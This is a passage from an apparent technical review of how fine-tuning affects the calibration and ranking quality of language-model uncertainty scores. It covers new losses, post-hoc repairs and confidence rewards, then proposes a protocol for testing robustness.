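Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, replace the usual loss with one that rewards high entropy where the model is wrong and low entropy where it is right. They call this uncertainty-aware causal language modelling. At each position, let P be the probability of the model's most probable token and H the entropy over the vocabulary. The function tanh squeezes H into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is

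if that token matches the target: −(1 − P) × log(1 − tanh H)

if it does not: −P × log(tanh H)

Training averages each kind of loss over its own tokens and adds the two averages. If only two tokens are possible, the values are:

| Probability of the preferred token | Loss if it is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The new loss penalizes confident mistakes far more than unsure ones, and it penalizes right answers more when the model is unsure. During training, the ordinary loss lowered the model's uncertainty on both right and wrong tokens, as expected from sharpening. The new loss lowered it on right tokens and raised it on wrong ones.

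Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned three models for three epochs and tested several ordinary scores. The table gives results for perplexity, an uncertainty score that orders answers the same way as average log probability. It also gives the rank correlation between perplexity and ROUGE-L, a graded measure of how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. A more negative correlation is better.

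| Model and dataset | AUROC, ordinary loss | AUROC, new loss | Correlation, ordinary loss | Correlation, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CoQA | 0.632 | 0.740 | −0.238 | −0.340 |
| Llama 2 13B, CoQA | 0.635 | 0.726 | −0.252 | −0.328 |
| Gemma 2B, CoQA | 0.761 | 0.784 | −0.363 | −0.406 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.819 | 0.839 | −0.586 | −0.601 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.833 | 0.835 | −0.585 | −0.586 |
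| Gemma 2B, TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.821 | −0.577 | −0.591 |

This is direct evidence that a change in training can improve the ranking ability of an ordinary score. The gain is clear on CoQA, where the model finds the answer in a passage, and slight on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall the answer. With semantic entropy, the correlation on TriviaQA weakened a little for both Llama models. Some of the benefit carried over to questions from a different dataset. After Llama 2 7B was tuned on CoQA, the AUROC of perplexity on TriviaQA was 0.826 with the new loss and 0.785 with the ordinary one.

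As printed, the formula penalises a wrong token without indicating which token would have been right, which is a weakness when training a model on new facts. The penalty may be enough when the model already gets most answers right, but a company training a model on its product codes would have to add the ordinary loss back in. When Krishnan and colleagues combined the two losses on CoQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.618 for Llama 2 7B, slightly worse than with the ordinary loss alone. The combination did better on questions about images.

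### Repairing a preference-trained model

Many people get a model only after its developer has finished preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix for such models. The four open models it studied had been trained with RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On multiple-choice questions, the models tended to put most of their probability on one option whether or not it was right. The fix was five epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the answers to 3,000 such questions, at a low learning rate.

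The kind of training that causes sharpening can also reduce overconfidence, because it pushes the right option up more when the model gives that option a low probability. The push is 0.98 if the model is confidently wrong and gives the right option a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 if the model already gives it 0.95. A short round of training therefore mostly corrects confident mistakes. Sharpening becomes the main effect once the model has fitted most of the examples.

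Xiao and colleagues also define a*, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with zero calibration error. A model below a* can regain calibration without losing accuracy, but a model above a* will always have some calibration error. They prove that a model with accuracy a can keep its calibration error within 2 × |a* − a|. For example, if a* is 60%, a model with 55% or 65% accuracy can stay within 0.10.

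Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate a* for a real model. The limit also depends on what training can achieve, because any model could reach an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. I read the theory as describing a trade-off during training, and it does not prove that accurate models have to be badly calibrated.

For models above the threshold, they train on the questions as well as the answers and add a calibration term. The term groups questions by confidence and pulls the confidence in each group towards its accuracy. Results for a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B were:

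| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.121 |
| Temperature scaling | 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.068 |
| Label smoothing | 63.7% | 0.190 | 0.101 |
| Training on answers | 64.1% | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| Training on questions and answers, with the calibration term | 83.4% | 0.090 | 0.081 |

Training on answers lowered the four models' ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's chat responses to the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, so the training did not make responses consistently worse. On the new dataset, temperature scaling did slightly better than this training for two of the four models.

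The accuracy gain of 21 points from 3,000 examples is surprisingly large, especially as accuracy on the new dataset rose by only two points, so I would want to rule out overlap between the training and test questions. It is also surprising that label smoothing barely helped, since it seems to differ from the successful repair only in its softer targets. Differences in how Xiao and colleagues trained the two versions might explain its small effect, but that effect is hard to reconcile with the gains Huang and colleagues found.

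### Rewards for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward the confidence that a model states along with its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the Brier score from the usual reward for being right. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

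Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last expression is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating p as its confidence in any given answer. Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The usual reward averages p whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

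Some rules that favour honest confidence fail in this combination. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared error, a model that reported 50% confidence and was right half the time would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The squared error avoids this problem because it can never exceed the one point earned by a right answer.

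Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with each reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several passages, and removed some of the relevant passages to create real uncertainty. They then tested both models on HotpotQA and six other datasets:

| Reward and score | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
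| Usual reward, token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, separate trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1% with the combined reward and 63.0% with the usual one. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

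The combined reward directly improves stated confidence but not token probabilities. On HotpotQA, the answer token probabilities of the model trained the usual way still ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did (0.72 against 0.69), although they were far too high. A reasoning model has generally settled on an answer before writing it out, so the final tokens get probabilities near 1. On the other datasets, stated confidence ranked answers better, but its ECE of 0.21 is still too large for a fixed threshold.

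Later work has built on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to the same combination of correctness and Brier score. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong label with a target derived from entropy.

### Models tuned by others, and later fine-tuning

None of these methods helps a user who rents a finished model and cannot change its training. A company that fine-tunes with a standard recipe has much the same problem, because it cannot add a term to the loss. Under the earlier definition of robustness, a new objective narrows the range F to fine-tunings that use it. Two of the methods are less demanding. Anyone who can run the standard recipe once can run it three times for an ensemble, and anyone with the weights and some labelled questions can try the repair by Xiao and colleagues.

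A later fine-tuning may also undo the benefit. If label smoothing has held a target token at a probability of 0.90 and the next team trains on similar examples with the ordinary loss, the push of 0.10 returns and sharpening resumes. Luo, Wang and colleagues measured calibration over successive rounds of training and found that it was worse after preference training than after the supervised fine-tuning before it. The supervised round wasn't designed to protect calibration, so this result shows only that a further round can add error.

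Confidence learned from rewards may be just as easy to disturb. When Damani and colleagues added a supervised stage of 500 examples before reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it. Although that stage came before the calibration training, the result suggests that a little extra training can have broad effects. The main experiments on all these methods stop once the calibration training is complete, so they do not measure how much of the improvement in calibration would survive further fine-tuning.

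The best reply to these objections is that sharpening can only be prevented during training. If sharpening has only inflated the scores, fitting a temperature afterwards is an easier fix. But if it has pushed the scores of right and wrong answers alike to 0.999, most of the information needed to tell them apart is lost, and no correction to that score alone can restore it. Gains in ranking, such as those on CoQA, are therefore a much stronger reason to change the training than the falls in ECE that most of these studies emphasise.

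A company that controls its own fine-tuning can also use the new objective every time, so that later rounds don't undo the improvement in calibration. The loss designed by Krishnan and colleagues added only 6–7% to training time. Before adopting it, the company should compare it with ordinary fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling, using the same labelled answers and measuring both AUROC and ECE.

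## Why robustness is hard to test, and a design that would test it

A company that runs this comparison can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Fine-tuning changes a model's answers, their length and their accuracy as well as its confidence, and each of these changes can move AUROC by itself. Chance can also move it in a small test. Most of these problems are fairly simple to fix.

### A starting model that fails every question

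An untuned model may fail the task altogether. If every output has a quality of zero, the average quality stays at zero whichever outputs one discards. The areas for the score, the oracle and random discarding are then all zero, and

PRR = (0 − 0) / (0 − 0)

which has no value, although software may still print one. This probably explains the constant values of 0.500 or −0.500 noted earlier for two models on arithmetic in *Confident in a Confidence Score*. For the other four models, the PRR before tuning was exactly 0.0 for every score. These four include BART and Flan-T5, for which the study also reports changes of about 0.47, although none of their PRR values after tuning is further from zero than 0.056. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, and neither is good evidence about fine-tuning.

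A model that gets one answer right out of 1,000 is hardly more useful for testing a confidence metric than one that gets none right. Its AUROC is defined, but it depends entirely on where that one answer falls in the confidence ranking.

Researchers should therefore report accuracy next to every AUROC or PRR, and omit the score if there are fewer than about 50 right or 50 wrong answers. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt often gets a base model to attempt the task. Researchers can also start from the model after one epoch of fine-tuning, as *Confident in a Confidence Score* did when it compared the last epoch with the first, but they then miss any harm done during that epoch.

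### Answers and scores that change together

AUROC can fall even if the score treats every kind of answer exactly as it did before. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and fine-tuning corrects the 30 mistakes that the score used to catch:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with confidence 0.9 | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong answers with confidence 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers with confidence 0.2 | 30 | 0 |
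| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Error rate above a threshold of 0.8 | 29% | 20% |

AUROC drops to chance because only the hard mistakes are left. Yet users who see the answers above the threshold are better off.

To separate the two effects, both models can score one fixed set of answers. A model can compute the probability of any text, including an answer that another model wrote. One collects the answers of the base model and the tuned model, and has each model score both sets. The AUROC might be:

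| | Scored by the base model | Scored by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's answers | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Tuned model's answers | 0.72 | 0.66 |

An ordinary before-and-after test would compare an AUROC of 0.80 with one of 0.66, a drop of 0.14. Changing only the scoring model lowers AUROC by 0.06 in either row, so the score accounts for less than half of the drop. The other 0.08 arises because the answers are harder to rank, whichever model scores them.

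This works for token probabilities, P(True), probes and CoCoA, which compares new samples with one given answer. It doesn't work for semantic entropy, which describes a model's samples as a whole. Short answers are best, because a model may give another model's answer a low probability due to its wording. The fixed set can explain a drop, but the ordinary test is still needed because users only see the tuned model's own answers.

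Another check compares confidence in answers of equal quality before and after tuning, such as the average confidence in translations with a COMET score between 0.7 and 0.8. If confidence rises equally at every level of quality, the company only needs a new threshold. If it rises most for bad translations, the metric also ranks translations less accurately by quality.

Answers whose quality did not change need their own group, because these are the cases in which a change in confidence needs explaining. *Confident in a Confidence Score* classifies 98% of BART's changes on arithmetic as "concordant", meaning that confidence and quality moved in the same direction between the first epoch and the last. But from one epoch to the next, both rose in only 1.6% of cases, so the 98% probably consists mostly of answers that were equally right or wrong throughout.

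### Errors in marking the answers

Matching on quality requires a sound measure of quality. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested seven methods of marking answers, using eight uncertainty scores, four models and four question-answering datasets. Four people also marked 450 of the answers. The table gives the agreement between each method and these people as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

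| Method of marking | Agreement with each person |
|---|---|
| Another of the four people | 0.83–0.86 |
| AlignScore, a model trained for the purpose | 0.82–0.87 |
| A language model prompted to act as judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| ROUGE-L, full recall of the reference | 0.71–0.75 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 threshold of 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Word overlap (F1), threshold of 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 threshold of 0.5 | 0.00 |

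Several well-known evaluations, including the one by Kuhn and colleagues, used the threshold in the last row. That threshold may have suited models that gave shorter answers.

These errors bias the evaluation as well as adding noise, because both the errors and many confidence scores depend on length. The probability of a whole output had a correlation of 0.9, in absolute value, with its length. Santilli and colleagues also tried using the number of tokens in the answer as a confidence score. It competed well with real scores when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when a language model graded them.

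An extreme case shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are short and 50 are long, and half of each group is right. A score that is high for short answers and low for long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. If the marking method counts every long answer as wrong, 25 short answers are marked right, while 25 short and 50 long answers are marked wrong. The measured AUROC is then (25 × 0.5 + 50 × 1) / 75, or about 0.83.

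Fine-tuning often changes the length of answers, so it can create or remove this illusion. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured question-answering quality by F1, so its gains in PRR on that task may partly reflect shorter answers. Learned scores can also learn the bias. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels, and its scores had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with answer length. A probe trained on a language model's labels showed no such correlation.

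Random errors in marking are less harmful when comparing scores, since they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any score. They can still spoil a test of fine-tuning. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a share e of each marked wrongly at random,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose a confidence score's true AUROC stays at 0.80 after tuning, but the tuned model's style raises the marking error rate from 5% to 20%. The measured AUROC would then fall from 0.77 to 0.68.

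Exact match is the safest measure of correctness where the task allows it. For other tasks, a language model can mark the answers if people check a sample of its decisions for both the base model and the tuned one. The judge should be a different model from the one that supplies the confidence score, because Santilli and colleagues warn that the judge's errors could otherwise be correlated with the score's. Every test should also include answer length as a baseline, and results should be treated with suspicion if the confidence score barely beats it.

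### Questions with several right answers

Even perfect marking leaves a problem when a question has several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare a model's probabilities p for the possible answers with a true distribution p*, which describes how likely each answer is to be the expected one. They measure the model's ignorance by the divergence

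Σ_i p*_i × log( p*_i / p_i )

Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If both are equally good, the divergence is zero and the model has nothing left to learn. If only one is right, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. A score computed from p is the same in both cases.

The argument extends to any number of answers K. The least probable answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so if it is the only right one, the divergence is at least log K. If p* equals p, the divergence is zero. A formula that uses only p gives the same value in both cases. But when every question has exactly one right answer, high entropy does guarantee ignorance, because no answer, including the right one, has a high probability.

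To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* from how often the subject of a question and each answer occur together in Wikipedia. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The table shows how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's ignorance, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Single answer, base | Single answer, instruction-tuned | Several answers, base | Several answers, instruction-tuned |
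|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

On questions with a single answer, instruction tuning cost semantic entropy about 0.15 for Gemma and Qwen. On questions with several answers it appeared to do almost no harm, because the score was already close to chance. A test set full of such questions would therefore make a fragile score look robust. (Linear probes fitted to each model went the other way on single-answer questions, rising from 0.66 to 0.72 for Gemma and from 0.65 to 0.75 for Qwen.)

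However, the divergence can exaggerate the problem for a user. A model asked for one component of the fire triangle might say "heat" 98% of the time, and "fuel" and "oxygen" 1% of the time each. All three answers are right, but by the Wikipedia counts they should be about equally common, so the divergence is about 1.9. It would be just as high for a trivia question on which the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.15.

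It makes more sense to test confidence scores by accepting any right answer, as Goloburda and colleagues do. The scores then rank answers less well on questions with several right answers, but still well above chance. In their results, which score performs best can also depend on the mixture of questions. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning, had the highest PRR on single-answer questions (0.644, against 0.580 for output probability). When they added questions with several answers and ambiguous questions, its PRR fell to 0.379, below the 0.415 for output probability.

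A test of robustness should therefore label each question by type, report results for each type separately, and keep the proportions of the types the same before and after tuning. Goloburda and colleagues built their question set in a way that is easy to copy. They had GPT-5 write single-answer, several-answer and ambiguous versions of each question, and people then checked the results. However, fine-tuning can resolve an ambiguity. "How long does a refund take?" has one right answer for a model that a company has trained on its own policy, so people should label the questions with the tuned model's purpose in mind.

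### Chance

With m right and n wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly

√( (m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n) )

With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.058, so the 95% interval extends about 0.11 either way. If the tests before and after tuning use different questions, the standard error of the change is 0.082, and a fall from 0.65 to 0.50 could be due to chance. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error of a single AUROC drops to 0.018. If the model instead gets 95% of the 1,000 questions right, the standard error is 0.042, because only 50 answers are wrong. Using the same questions before and after tuning usually makes the estimate of the change more precise, since an unlucky selection then affects both results.

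Testing on more questions does not remove the variation between training runs. Each run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* used three seeds per combination. For Gemma 2 9B on translation, the PRR of average log probability changed by 0.019 on average between the first epoch and the last, with a standard deviation of 0.159. Three runs with that much variation give a 95% interval of about ±0.39, so the result is compatible with a large fall or a large gain. Ten runs with the same variation would narrow the interval to ±0.11.

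Testing many scores at once also produces false positives. If fine-tuning changed nothing, 216 tests at the 5% level would still give about 11 "significant" results. The study uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/216, the next with 0.05/215, and so on until one fails. This limits false positives but makes real changes hard to detect with three seeds. Only two falls after the first epoch were significant, but this is weak evidence that the others were harmless. A better plan is to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

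The worst-case definition of robustness is especially sensitive to chance. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.75 after each of 20 fine-tunings, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the 20 results will be about 0.71 on average, so the score will appear to have a weakness that doesn't exist. A test can avoid this by using half of the questions and seeds to find the worst fine-tuning and the other half to measure its AUROC.

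### Scores chosen after the results are known

Picking the best result can make a useless score look informative. If 12 independent scores are all useless, and each is tested on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.59 on average. Retesting the winner on new questions exposes this kind of luck.

Testing the chosen confidence score on new questions doesn't show whether it works only for the kinds of fine-tuning used to choose it. A score chosen after three epochs with LoRA may fail after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Researchers should therefore hold out whole recipes (a training method together with its data and settings) for testing. For example, they might develop a score on models trained by supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, then test it on models that had preference training. Changing an adapter's rank from 8 to 16 would be too small a difference to count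 as a new recipe.

Researchers have to fix every adjustable choice before they look at the held-out recipes. These choices include the formula, the direction of the score, the layer of a probe, the k in a beam ratio, the point at which the PRR curve stops and any rescaling. For the last of these, *Confident in a Confidence Score* notes that the range for its percentages should in practice come from a validation set instead of the test set.

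### Commercial models

Many companies fine-tune a commercial model through its developer's service, which may limit them to testing the model's stated confidence and the agreement between its samples. They also can't inspect the developer's earlier stages of training.

Developers publish little that would help test robustness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, though they describe their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. Six of the nine model families have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can measure their calibration. Only the developers can fully measure it for the other three, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

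Reporting these results would take little extra work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that calibration measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, and that most current benchmarks already supply both. A developer could publish the results for the model after pre-training, after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning. Until developers do this, the full test has to use open models, with a smaller test for commercial ones. Anyone running the smaller test should record the exact model version and run the before-and-after tests close together, in case the developer updates the model in between.

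### A full protocol

The following design combines these remedies. Its numbers are proposals, chosen to keep the work affordable.

| Part | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Arithmetic, factual questions, translation, and questions about invented product codes |
| Starting models | Three open models from different developers, including one reasoning model |
| Recipe for development | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA |
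| Held-out recipes | Full supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| Amount of training | 200 or 2,000 examples, with results after 1, 3 and 10 epochs |
| Repeats | Five seeds |
| Test questions | 3,000 per task, in three equal groups by distance from the training data |

The design includes product codes because no model can have learned them in pre-training, so any knowledge of them must come from the fine-tuning. It includes a reasoning model because Goloburda and colleagues left such models out of their tests. Without reinforcement learning on translation, which has no simple check for correctness, the design needs 450 training runs. That is a lot, but *Confident in a Confidence Score* did all its fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, and a group with several could manage most of these runs.

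Two controls would show what a score responds to. In one, researchers teach the model 1,000 invented facts correctly and another 1,000 wrongly, with one consistent wrong answer per question, then test it on reworded questions about all of them. The test needs both kinds of fact because AUROC is undefined without right answers. *Position* argues that most current scores measure how consistent a model is and miss answers that are stable but wrong. If so, their AUROC on these questions should be close to 0.5. By the earlier answer-swap argument, a score based only on the model's probabilities can't be expected to pass this control, so the result belongs outside the stated range of fine-tunings. A company could use it to estimate how much damage bad training data could do unnoticed.

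In the other control, the model trains on its own answers to the training questions. This teaches it nothing new, so its accuracy should hardly change, but its probabilities will still become sharper. A fall in AUROC here is fairly clear evidence that the training has damaged the score itself.

Researchers should measure distance from the training data with a separate, fixed model. If they used the tuned model's activations, which change during training, a question could move from "far" to "near" even though neither the question nor the data had changed. Each distance group also needs enough right and wrong answers to estimate its own AUROC, and 500 of each gives a standard error of about 0.02.

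For every score, the results should include:

- the floor, which is the lowest AUROC or PRR under any held-out recipe, measured again on fresh questions and seeds;
- the drop from the starting model, with the part due to scoring separated out by means of the fixed answers;
- the threshold shift.

To find the threshold shift, researchers choose the threshold at which 10% of the starting model's accepted answers are wrong. They then apply the same threshold to the tuned model and report the error rate and the share of answers accepted for each distance group. They also report how far the threshold would have to move to bring the error rate back to 10%. The untuned model has no information about the product codes, so for these, researchers can use the model after a first round of fine-tuning as the starting model and test it after a second round.

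### Results that would favour each approach

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of labelled answers from the tuned model. Testing with 0, 250 and 1,000 labelled answers would cover most companies. The natural baseline is average log probability, with and without a fitted temperature.

| Approach | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| New scores | With no labels, the score stays above the floor under every held-out recipe and beats average log probability and answer length |
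| Recalibration | Ranking hardly drops, the threshold shifts a lot, and 250 labels bring the error rate back to 10% in every distance group |
| Learned scores | An old predictor keeps its ranking on the tuned model, or one refitted with 250 labels ranks better than a recalibrated score |
| Changed training | Ordinary scores rank badly after standard recipes even with a fitted temperature, but rank well after the new one, at equal accuracy |

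Some results would count heavily against an approach. If a new score does well only on the recipe used for development, its formula probably depends on a peculiarity of that recipe. Recalibration against the base model should do worst on the product codes, but if it also does badly on ordinary factual questions, there is little reason to prefer it to using 250 labels. A learned score that passes the wrong-facts control only after refitting still needs labels after every fine-tuning. If the company expects someone else to adapt the model later, a change in training has to keep working after a further round of ordinary fine-tuning.

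The best method may well differ between budgets and tasks. Recalibration could be best for arithmetic, where reference answers don't need human labeling, while a new score could be best for translation, where each label takes a person several minutes. If every method falls below the floor on some recipe, a company can still use that recipe, but it should have people check the answers instead of relying on a threshold.
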